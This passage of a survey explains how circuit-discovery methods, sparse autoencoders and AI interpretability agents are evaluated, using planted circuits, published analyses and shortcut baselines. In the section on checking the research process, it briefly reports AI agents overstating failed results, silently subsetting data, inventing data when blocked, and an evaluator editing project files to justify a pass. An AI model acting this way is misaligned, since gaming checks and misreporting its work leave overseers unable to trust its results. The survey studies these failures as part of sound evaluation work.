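With replacement values from other prompts, the rates were:

| Method that found the circuits | Language-model tasks | Planted circuits |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 7.2% |
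| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 2.5% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 8.4% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 16.2% |

Most of these mistakes were between circuits that were nearly as good as each other. In misranked pairs from the language models, the circuit that faithfulness ranked higher was on average only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points worse. With planted circuits, the average difference was under half a point.

The losses can be much larger with other replacement values. With zeros, faithfulness misranked the edited year-comparison circuits far more often, and the circuit it wrongly ranked higher was on average 25.5 points worse. However, Q still used values from other prompts, and a measure that also used zeros might have ranked the circuits differently.

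Even when F and Q use the same kind of replacement, F compares all the output probabilities, while Q compares only the chosen answer. If two answers are almost tied, a tiny change in probability can change which one is chosen, but a much larger change elsewhere may leave the choice the same. This presumably causes some of the misrankings.

Geng and colleagues suspected that the altered inputs reaching a circuit also caused misrankings. To test this, they chose 100 misranked pairs in which the circuit ranked higher on faithfulness was at least half a point worse and the mistake persisted on fresh prompts. For each pair, they restored some of the replaced signals to their full-model values, leaving both circuits unchanged. They tried up to 50 selections of signals and checked the successful ones on held-out prompts. In 96 cases, at least one selection made the better circuit rank higher on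 faithfulness.

In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections corrected the ranking, and the first successful selection typically contained one group of 17 connections. These corrections are good evidence that the replaced signals contributed to the mistakes. However, the search started from wrong rankings and looked only for corrections, so it does not show how often restoring signals would make a correct ranking wrong. Restored signals may also give a circuit information that it could not compute itself, which is why Geng and colleagues do not offer restoration as a new score.

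A planted circuit can fail a faithfulness check. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the planted circuit with average values, all at once, accuracy in the 14 models that sort inputs into categories ranged from 63% to 100%. The running-fraction model never came within 0.05 of the correct fraction. Its training had tested outside components one at a time, and replacing many together can push a network into states it never normally reaches. For 69 later models, they changed the training to replace about half of the outside components together, so that one could not compensate for another. The ten planted circuits that Geng and colleagues used come from this later group and gave the full model's answer 97% to 100% of the time, though in a test that used values from other inputs instead of averages.

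### Whether the planted circuit is the only right answer

Edge-level scoring gives full marks only for the circuit that the testers planted, but a network may contain other correct answers. Méloux and colleagues found many in the tiny networks they searched exhaustively. They tested whether an algorithm matched a network by replacing internal values with those from another input and checking whether both gave the same output. Gupta and colleagues used the same kind of test in training the InterpBench models, and took a perfect score as a sign that a model contained the planted program. But in the XOR network, two different algorithms had perfect scores, so a perfect score for the planted program does not rule out a different program that would score just as well.

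InterpBench's third penalty should remove some alternatives, because it stops components outside the circuit from affecting the answer, at least individually. It does not exclude alternatives inside the circuit. For example, an attention head can act through its choice of positions to read from, the information it copies from them, or both. Gupta and colleagues fixed which heads take part but not how each one acts, so they scored whole heads and ignored these differences.

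Connections are a bigger difficulty because the training fixed the roles of components but didn't specify which connections the network should use between them. The answer key takes its list of connections from the compiled program. Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the listed connections could remove signals that the planted components send, so they kept every outgoing connection from each component to reproduce what it does. In one model, this turned a list of 30 connections into a circuit of 587. If a tool returns an unlisted connection between two planted components, edge-level scoring counts it as an error, even if the network uses it.

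The same experiments give a rough idea of how many circuits could pass. On all ten planted tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found matched the full model's answers at least as often, on average, as the planted circuit did. On each task, its 30 runs produced between 25 and 30 different circuits, at most one of which could be the planted circuit. Many of the differences may be trivial, because the circuits had to be as large as the expanded answer key, which left plenty of room for connections that hardly matter. Even so, the results show that correct behaviour cannot identify one exact set of connections.

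A circuit can also match an answer key closely and still work poorly. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* took the human-identified circuit for indirect object identification and found the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of its components. That circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, and the equivalent circuit for comparing years had only 51%. One missing connection can stop a circuit from working, so an overlap score that counts all connections equally may be high even when an essential one is missing. Testers should therefore run the returned circuit as well as compare it with the key.

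### From planted circuits to ordinary language models

MIB makes it possible to compare methods on a planted circuit and on ordinary models. For ordinary models, which have no answer key, Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. They then computed how far the curve lay from perfect faithfulness on average, so 0 is the best result. On indirect object identification, the results included:

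| Method | Planted circuit: AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
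| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

A method's score on the planted circuit is a poor guide to its other two scores. Exact patching came last on the planted circuit and first on GPT-2 Small. Information flow routes, which looks for similar signals at the two ends of a connection without changing the network, equalled one version of EAP-IG on the planted circuit but was barely better than random on Qwen-2.5. Part of the disagreement must arise because the planted score measures recovery of a known circuit, while the other two measure faithfulness, which has its own faults. A single planted model also cannot reliably distinguish methods with scores as close as 0.71 and 0.73.

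EAP-IG did best on average across MIB's tasks and ordinary models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on MIB improved circuit discovery by combining several methods and by filtering out components with unstable effects. Mueller and colleagues keep one set of test prompts private, with names and objects that don't appear in the public sets for this task. This makes it harder to tune a method to particular prompts, but ordinary models still have no known correct circuit to check the results against.

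Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, tried a compromise between planted and ordinary models. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP block to be active at a time, which pushes neurons to specialise. A grader using descriptions written by a language model was right 87% of the time about whether a neuron was active, compared with 61% for a conventional model that predicted text equally well.

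Testers can compare features from other tools against the neurons, which are a known set of units. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, while a sparse autoencoder learns only to reconstruct the output. Korznikov and colleagues matched each neuron's output direction to the closest feature each tool had learned. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the sparse autoencoder.

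For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that almost reproduced the model's confidence in "eat". They identified the neurons by ablation and judged them by faithfulness. Nobody had planted a circuit in this model, however, so they had no independent list of the neurons that should have been in the circuit.

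## AI agents asked to reproduce published circuit analyses

Ordinary language models have no planted circuit to serve as an exact correct answer, so some testers use a published human analysis instead. In *replication-based evaluation*, they give an agent the same network and task and score how closely its explanation matches the published one. Haklay and colleagues did this with six circuits, then looked for reasons the scores might be unreliable.

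### The circuit for indirect object identification

The best known of the six comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A simple procedure is enough: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one left. Working backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that carry out something like this procedure:

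| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal a repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition ("S" for subject) | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Read "Mary" and copy it to the output |
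| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the names they read, perhaps as a hedge |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over if the name movers are removed |

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads, they were surprised to find that backup heads largely compensated, and the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

On its own, the circuit kept 87% of the full model's preference for the right name. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. For the worst sets, the difference was almost as large as the original preference, so the circuit is incomplete. They skipped some checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time, and left the MLP blocks for later work. Haklay and colleagues used the 18 heads left after excluding the backup group.

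### What the agent did

Their agent had three main tools. An attention map shows which earlier words a head reads from. The *logit lens* converts a component's output directly into word probabilities, as if there were no later layers. The instructions required the agent to use the third tool, activation patching, because the other two only observe the network. The agent could also write its own prompts. For one of the name movers, it tried swapping the order of the names, adding a third person and replacing the people with companies.

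The agent concluded that this name mover head identifies the human recipient of an action. In the published circuit, the S-inhibition heads do most of the identifying, and the name mover copies whichever name they direct it to. But the agent's answer is still closer to the published description of name movers than to the other five descriptions, so a grader choosing among the six would presumably mark it correct.

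The six tasks differ a good deal in how easy they are to guess:

| Task | Model | Published groups | Components in the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 Small | 6 | 4 of 18 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 7 | 4 of 14 |
| Give a year later than 1732 | GPT-2 Small | 2 | 8 of 12 |
| Finish an acronym such as CEO | GPT-2 Small | 3 | 4 of 8 |
| Recall the colour of a listed object | GPT-2 XL | 3 | 11 of 27 |
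| Recall which object is in which box | LLaMA-7B | 4 | 40 of 61 |

Haklay and colleagues had the agent sort the components into groups and describe what each group does. They then had GPT-5 match each description to a published one, and they also compared the agent's groups with the published groups.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls but scored about the same as a one-shot system, in which the same language model received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in a single pass. The extra experiments may still have improved the explanations in ways the score doesn't measure. The scoring gives no credit for testing a hypothesis on new kinds of prompt or for ruling out an alternative, and it cannot distinguish a rough description from a precise one if both match the same published entry.

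The testers also told both systems which components belonged to the circuit, which layer each was in, and which position in the sentence to study. On the year task, the two published groups are the four MLP blocks and the eight attention heads, so a component's type reveals its group. On the box task, a system that called every head a "value fetcher" would be right about two-thirds of the time. In the indirect-object circuit, the groups occupy successive ranges of layers with almost no overlap. A useful baseline for these shortcuts would be a language model given the task and the component's location, but no experimental results.

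In a forum post, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe a similar tie on a different problem, explaining the features of a sparse autoencoder. Their agent could test hypotheses and change the features' activity, yet it averaged 81.6% on 27 features, against 83.8% for Delphi, a standard pipeline for describing features. Human experts with similar tools scored 67.6%. For one feature, an expert's careful description, which covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date", scored 59% when the grading model used it to predict which sentences activate the feature. Delphi's answer, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The experts' descriptions covered weak activations and exceptions, which made them hard for the grading model to apply. A tie between an agent and a simpler system may therefore reflect the scoring method more than the agent's ability.

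### Remembered findings and informed guesses

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind both systems, to describe the indirect-object circuit without running experiments or searching the web. It named Wang and colleagues' paper and listed heads by layer and number. It placed all 16 heads from five of the six groups correctly, but wrongly added two heads to the duplicate-token group. The same problem arises when a language model has already learned the facts withheld from a knowledge graph.

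The agent's work gave no obvious sign that memory might have played a part. Claude never said that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations avoided the paper's vocabulary, although the one-shot system did call one head's behaviour a "name mover" pattern. Neither system reproduced the published answer perfectly. A tester who read the transcripts, or who expected a model with the answer in memory to score 100%, would probably have ruled memory out. For this reason, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* leaves both available indirect-object circuits out of its benchmark.

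GPT-5, the grader, recalled the circuit less accurately. It credited the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also described two duplicate-token heads as previous-token heads.

In the box task, a model reads a prompt like "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q... Box F contains the" and must answer "apple". Each time Haklay and colleagues asked, Claude said that it did not know of a circuit for this task. It then described how such a circuit would have to work: early heads tie each object to its box, middle heads carry that information forward, and late heads find the box in question and copy out its contents. This broadly agrees with the published account, in which some heads locate the right box and others fetch the object. But the details were no use, because Claude suggested that retrieval typically happens in layers 8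 to 11, whereas the published value fetchers are in layers 14 to 29.

An informed guess, unlike a remembered answer, may well be right about a network nobody has analysed if the network solves the task in the obvious way. But it will miss any mechanism that would surprise a researcher. Guessing is also a normal way to begin an investigation, and it becomes a shortcut only when testers attribute an answer to the experiments that the agent could have given without them.

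### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results on the indirect-object task. For each tool, they shuffled the numbers in the real result and mixed the two versions:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 the model is given the real result, and at α = 1 it is given only shuffled numbers. If a system worked from memory, its accuracy should hardly change as α increases. Each system ran three times at each of α = 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Accuracy barely changed up to 0.7 and then fell sharply.

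The fall means that memory cannot explain everything, but the flat stretch before it has two possible explanations. Claude may have recalled the answer from memory when the evidence was poor. Or it may have identified the answer despite the noise, which is easier than the values of α suggest. Suppose the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 80%, and shuffling moves that 80% to a random word. At α = 0.6, the agent sees the random word at 48% and "Mary" at 32%. If the random word changes from prompt to prompt while the right name always scores well, the pattern is still visible.

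The results at high noise are also ambiguous, because shuffled numbers point to wrong answers as well as removing the evidence. A model that follows these misleading results might still have given the published answer if it had received no results. A sharper test would show the agent genuine results from a different head. An agent told that it was studying a name mover but given an induction head's results would describe an induction head if it relied on the evidence, or a name mover if it relied on memory. It would also help to run the original noise test on a circuit that the model cannot have read about, because any flat stretch there could not come from remembering a paper.

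### When the published answer is wrong

Some disagreements between the agent and the human experts were due to problems with the answer key. One head published as a "previous-token" head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 samples. An agent that repeated the paper's label for this head would score better than one that measured what the head does.

Haklay and colleagues checked each of the 40 value fetchers in the box circuit on 500 examples. These heads are supposed to attend to the correct object and copy it to the output. Only 12 of them attended most strongly to the correct object more than half the time, and one did so in only 2% of cases. For five heads, the word they promoted most was usually an object from the wrong box. The label may still fit the group, since many weak contributions can add up to the right answer, but it describes several of the heads poorly.

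The key also assigns the same head to three of the circuit's four groups. That may well be accurate, because a head can do several jobs, but scoring designed for one role per head can't handle it well.

### Swapping heads instead of consulting experts

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no published answer. It rests on *swap-invariance*: if two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's predictions nearly unchanged. A head's weights fall into two parts. The KQ part determines which words the head reads from, and the OV part determines what it copies from them. The experimenters swap each part separately and measure how far the model's next-word probabilities move, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

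distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ × (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV),

averaged over 40 examples. Name movers and negative name movers, for instance, read the same names but push their scores in opposite directions. Swapping their KQ parts should therefore change little, and swapping their OV parts should change a lot.

The distances can then be used to judge any proposed grouping. For each head, let a be its average distance to the others in its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The *silhouette score* is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two, so it is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and negative for heads that would fit better elsewhere. The average scores were:

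| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent | One-shot system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which suggests that the measure captures something real, though their absolute scores were low. On four of the five tasks, runs with tighter groups also tended to agree better with the published groups. The rank correlation ranged from 0.74 for the GPT-2 Small indirect-object circuit to 0.03 for the Pythia one. On acronyms, the best run of each system scored 0.30, well above the experts. The published grouping may have room for improvement, the score may reward something besides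 shared function, or, with only eight heads to sort, the result may be luck.

The score measures how interchangeable the heads in a group are, not whether the group's description is correct, so a tight group with a completely wrong description scores just as well. It covers only attention heads, and it excludes the year task because all the heads there belong to one group. Two heads that contribute almost nothing would look interchangeable whatever they do, because swapping them changes nothing. Heads in neighbouring layers may also be easier to swap than heads far apart, since they receive similar inputs. Random groups do not control for this, so groups made purely by layer would be a stronger baseline. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept.

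### Checking the research process

A match with the published answer says nothing about how the agent reached it. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that inspects the work itself. Their MechEvalAgent receives the plan, code, data and report from an interpretability project and applies a checklist in three areas:

- **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
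- **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether a fresh session that cannot see the report gets the same results.
- **Generalisability:** whether the findings hold for another model, new data or a related task.

In one project, an AI agent tried to replicate the indirect-object circuit. The agent wrote that its results "strongly supported" the hypothesis, but its circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's preference for the right name, so it slightly favoured the wrong one. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. If testers had only compared its conclusion with the paper, they could have missed the failed experiment. In another replication, the agent calculated a correlation on the first 20 examples without saying so.

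Across 30 projects, ten of them written by people, MechEvalAgent agreed with human reviewers on more than 80% of checklist judgements. Agreement dropped to about 45% when the evaluator could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, partly because evaluators marked too many items as failures. The full version caught 67 of the 87 problems that people found and raised 51 more. The reviewers were three of the paper's own authors, with one assigned to each project, so these figures are fairly rough. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, until Bai and colleagues restricted its access.

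Other work also supports checking more than the final write-up. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) had a language model look for methodological flaws in machine-learning research by AI systems. It was 51% accurate when given only the paper and 74% accurate when also given the logs and code. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) describes an agent whose "validation" of a circuit only checked whether each component was on a list the agent had been given. *You and Your Research Agent*, by the interpretability research company Goodfire, describes agents that invented data when a bug blocked them, or mistook a bug for a breakthrough. Goodfire now has a second model criticise the first one's work, sometimes while the experiment is still running.

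These checks are good at catching claims that the experiments do not support. They are worse at catching an agent that has memorized the answer and works carefully, because it can choose experiments that will confirm that answer, and those experiments will replicate.

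## AI agents asked to explain planted circuits

A published circuit is a poor test for an agent that has read the paper about it, and some of the circuit's labels may be wrong. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues try to avoid both problems by testing agents on planted circuits. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 of the InterpBench models, the small transformers trained to carry out compiled programs. The testers tell the agent which components form the circuit, and the agent has to explain what each one does and what task the whole circuit performs.

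### Five labels for 163 components

The 84 circuits have 163 components, just under two each on average. Khan and colleagues traced every component back to the line of the program that it carries out. They then wrote a short description of its role and gave it one of five labels:

| Label | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the value at each position, for instance by squaring it | MLP block | 72 |
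| Combiner | Merges two or more earlier signals into one | MLP block | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a yes-or-no property of the current symbol | MLP block | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for instance as a count | Attention head | 32 |
| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

In the model that computes the running fraction of "x", the MLP block that detects "x" is an indicator, and the attention head that averages its signal is an aggregator.

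The agent receives up to five examples of the model's inputs and outputs, the list of components, and tools for running the model. It does not receive a description of the task.

### Observing, hypothesising and validating

Khan and colleagues' agent, HYVE, works through the components one at a time:

1. **Observe.** The agent plans what to measure, writes and runs the code, and summarises the results. At this stage it may read the model's activations but not change them.
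2. **Hypothesise.** It proposes a role for the component, based on the observation and the examples.
3. **Validate.** It designs an experiment that changes the component's output, runs it, and decides whether the result supports the hypothesis. Its instructions are to treat an unclear result as a refutation.

After a refutation, the agent returns to the second step. It has three attempts, and if none succeeds, it keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative answer. It receives the five labels only after it has finished with every component. It then picks a label for each component, writes the descriptions and infers the task.

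On the running-fraction model, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first compared the MLP block's outputs for different letters. The output for "x" was a distance of about 2.65 from the others, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart. The agent proposed that the block detects "x". To test this, it gave an "x" the block's output for another letter, and then did the reverse. Each swap had 97% to 99% of the effect expected from changing the letter itself. The agent correctly chose "indicator".

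### Scores and graders

Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with three leading commercial models of early 2026 and a smaller open-weight model:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of component descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

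A program can check the labels, but the descriptions need a judge, so GPT-5.4 and Gemini each graded every description. The lower grade counted. A component description could be wrong, partly correct or correct. For the circuit that computes the running fraction of "x"s, one agent wrote that the attention head attends mainly to the positions with an "x". The head actually attends equally to all positions so far, and averaging the "x" signals over them gives the fraction. If it attended only to the "x" positions, the average would always be 1. The description earned partial credit because it got the head's general role right.

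Both graders were also among the four models tested, so they might have favoured their own answers. Each gave its own model a slightly higher task score than the other grader did, but both ranked the four models in the same order. Two graduate students also graded a sample of 17 components without knowing which model had written each explanation. Khan and colleagues measured agreement between the students and the language models with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for tasks. The grades therefore seem to be a reasonable measure of whether an explanation matches the answer key, though they do not measure how the agent arrived at it.

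The students judged GPT-5.4's validation plans to be the soundest of the four, but nearly half of its code failed. As a result, it often ended with a tentative answer, though such answers could still earn full marks.

### How much a component's type gives away

Each label applies to only one type of component. Mappers, combiners and indicators are always MLP blocks (72 + 33 + 15 = 120), and aggregators and routers are always attention heads (32 + 11 = 43). Component names such as "L0_MLP" give the agent the type from the start. The same names appear in the public dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data.

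Khan and colleagues do not report a shortcut baseline for the labels, but their counts are enough to calculate several:

| Rule | Correct labels | Average over the five labels |
|---|---|---|
| Choose at random among all five | 20% | 20% |
| Always answer "mapper" | 72/163 = 44% | 20% |
| Choose at random among the labels for that type | 38% | 40% |
| Choose the most common label for that type | 104/163 = 64% | 40% |

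The last rule answers "mapper" for every MLP block and "aggregator" for every attention head, without running the model or reading the examples. It scores within three percentage points of Qwen3-Coder, which described only a quarter of the tasks correctly. Claude's score of 79% is about two-fifths of the way from this rule's score to a perfect score.

The comparison is a little harsh, since nobody told the agents how common each label was. But "mapper" is a natural default, because its definition covers almost any change to a single value. An agent that knew only the type would probably score between 38% and 64%. A simple improvement, shown in the right-hand column, is to calculate accuracy separately for each label and average the five results. Frequent labels then count no more than rare ones, and neither type rule scores above 40%.

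### Guessing the task from the examples

The task score has a different weakness, which is that a language model could describe some tasks from the examples alone, without examining the transformer. One example for the running-fraction model turns "c, x, a" into "0, 1/2, 1/3", and a few more like it would make the task fairly obvious. A spam detector's example is easier still, because it labels "Hi" as "not spam" and "offer" and "free" as "spam".

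Knowing a circuit's task also helps an agent explain its components. If a circuit for the running fraction consists of an MLP block followed by an attention head, the obvious guess is that the block detects "x" and the head takes the average. The 84 circuits have 163 components in total, and one circuit has ten of them, so at least 13 circuits have just one. For those circuits, describing the task comes close to describing the component.

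HYVE's instructions encourage the agent to rely on the examples. Before describing the task, the agent must check its answer against at least two of them, and it is told that "if the mechanisms conflict with the examples, prioritize the examples". This is sensible advice for getting the task right, but an agent that follows it can misunderstand the circuit and still earn the mark. Barez and colleagues point out that explanations based only on behaviour can be valuable if they predict what a model will do on new inputs. In a test of circuit explanation, however, they let the agent skip analysing the circuit.

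To see whether each stage helped, Khan and colleagues removed the observation stage in one version of HYVE and the validation stage in another:

| Correct task descriptions | Full HYVE | No observation | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 25% | 23% | 24% |

Every score fell, and the drops for Claude and Gemini are large enough to suggest that the experiments helped. The drops for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-Coder may be noise. When Khan and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 three times on 31 of the tasks, its task accuracy had a standard deviation of four points.

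Gemini scored 73% without observation, but that version still ran validation experiments on the model, so its score does not measure guessing alone. The version without validation still observed the model. Khan and colleagues did not report a baseline that had only the examples and the component names, with no access to the model, so it is unclear how much of the 83% Gemini could have earned by guessing.

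They also rated whether each hypothesis followed from the agent's own observation. For the three commercial models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses in the sample were fully supported. But a hypothesis that fits the observation may still have come from the examples, so the ratings do not rule out guessing either.

AI agents sometimes guess at an explanation without examining the model under study. Khan and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, the same language model and information as HYVE on 31 tasks, but let it choose its own procedure. Claude Code tested its explanation by intervening on the model under study in 15 tasks and only observed that model in 12. In the other four, it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. Claude Code and HYVE both described about 77% of the tasks correctly, although HYVE did better on labels and component descriptions.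 Claude Code's score covers all 31 tasks together, so it does not show how many of the four guesses were right.

Memorisation is still a concern, though a smaller one than it was with famous circuits. *Update metadata files*, posted by the Hugging Face user iarcuschin, gives one-line descriptions of 16 InterpBench tasks and the symbols each one uses. A language model trained on that page could recognise a task from its examples, though there is no evidence that any of these four did. The component labels are now public too, so the risk will be greater for later models.

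### Black-box functions in FIND

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an older benchmark, separates the evidence that testers supply from the evidence that an agent finds for itself. It has more than 2,000 planted functions for agents to describe, including formulas, operations on text, and simulated neurons that respond to a topic such as road transport. The agent can only choose inputs and look at the outputs, so FIND tests how well it investigates behaviour, not circuits. To grade a description, a language model uses it to pick which of three examples came from the function, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

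On the simulated neurons, an agent built on GPT-4 scored 56% when it chose its own test words. It tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a neuron that responds to *The New York Times*, for example. When people supplied ten words, two of them on the neuron's topic, GPT-4 scored 89% without running any experiments. Letting it experiment as well did not raise the score. Examples chosen by someone who knows the answer can therefore reveal most of it. Experiments did raise the score on factual relations, such as the capital of a country, from 74% to 92%.

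Llama 2, a weaker model, often made up a function's outputs instead of calling the function, so its scores provide an accidental baseline for guessing. Its smaller version scored 33% on text operations and 34% on neurons, no better than chance, so guessing apparently helps little on those tasks when an agent starts without examples. It scored 46% on factual relations, perhaps because there are fewer plausible relations to guess.

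The grading in FIND was lenient towards vague answers. For text operations, GPT-4's descriptions passed 82% of the tests, but the code it wrote reproduced the function's outputs exactly only 23% of the time. Some functions had a planted exception, such as returning the capital of every country except those in South America. GPT-4 almost always missed these exceptions. Only two of the ten test items covered the exception, so a description that ignored it could still pass the other eight.

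Testers could strengthen AgenticInterpBench by running the agent's account of the task as code on fresh inputs, which would expose vague descriptions. They could also plant exceptions that do not appear in the supplied examples, so that an agent that only read the examples would get the task wrong.

### A circuit in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on an ordinary language model, using a circuit that is much harder to guess. *All for One* (2025) had found that language models doing mental arithmetic bring the numbers together at the last position in a few middle layers, then do the calculation there late in the network. For sums of three numbers in Llama-3-8B, Khan and colleagues selected ten components. Five are attention heads that carry the numbers to the last position, two of them mainly as backups, and one is an MLP block that contributes to the calculation.

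The other four are decoys that seem to promote the right answer under the logit lens, but removing any one of them makes little or no difference. For instance, the last MLP block has the strongest such signal of the three blocks in the circuit, yet the model still gets 99% of the sums right without it.

Three people rated the agents' descriptions, and the majority view counted:

| | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
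|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude's work on one of the backup heads is good evidence of discovery, because a list of sums and answers would not have revealed the head's backup role. Claude first proposed that the head was a main carrier of the third number, but rejected the idea when removing the head had no effect. It then proposed that the head takes over when two stronger ones are missing. Removing all three heads lowered accuracy more than removing only the two stronger ones.

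Gemini had the best task score on the planted circuits and the best component descriptions by a small margin, but here it often mistook a logit-lens signal for a real contribution. It had little chance to make that mistake in the planted test, because every component it had to explain was part of the circuit.

Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models. Khan and colleagues also had to work out the answer key themselves, using the same kinds of experiment as the agents, so their key is less certain than a planted one. But testers could easily add decoys to a planted test by including components from outside the circuit in the list and crediting agents that recognise them.

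## Sparse autoencoders tested on planted features

The agents that explained planted circuits started with a list of components, but a sparse autoencoder has to find a network's features itself, because nothing in the network's design marks where they are. When researchers plant the features, they can count how many the autoencoder finds.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let x be the n activations that a network computes at one layer for one word. Researchers assume that x is the sum of a few feature directions, each multiplied by a strength, and that the network has far more features than n. The directions therefore can't all be at right angles to each other, so they overlap slightly, which is called *superposition*.

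The autoencoder has a larger number of units, called *latents*, often 16 to 64 for each activation. It computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder weights, W_enc, determine when each latent is active, and the function f sets most of the strengths in z to zero. The decoder weights, W_dec, give each latent a direction. The reconstruction x̂ adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its strength, and b_enc and b_dec are constants. Training adjusts all the weights and constants to minimise the average of

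loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in z)

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises activity, and λ sets the balance between them. Several newer designs limit activity directly. TopK keeps only the k strongest latents for each input. BatchTopK keeps the strongest across a whole batch, so a single input may use more or fewer than k. JumpReLU learns a minimum strength for each latent. Matryoshka autoencoders are also trained to reconstruct x from small groups of their latents alone, which pushes common features into those groups.

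The loss is calculated without using the true features, so latents that don't match them can minimise it. Suppose features A and B are at right angles and nearly always active together, each with strength 1. Two latents, one for each feature, reconstruct their sum perfectly with a total strength of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between A and B also reconstructs it perfectly, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower for the single latent, although it matches neither feature.

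### Recovering 3,200 planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made synthetic activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. Each activation was

x = Σ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ

where fᵢ is a planted direction, bᵢ is 1 if that feature is active and 0 if not, and cᵢ is a random strength. About 20 features were active at a time. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so they started with the correct number of features and the correct level of activity. Nobody knows either number for a real model.

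The usual measure of reconstruction is *explained variance*, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance of the activations. Korznikov and colleagues compared explained variance with recovery, counting a feature as recovered if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with some latent's direction.

In the more realistic version of the test, some features were active in one sample in 16 and others in only one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7% to 9%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK recovered three features out of 3,200.

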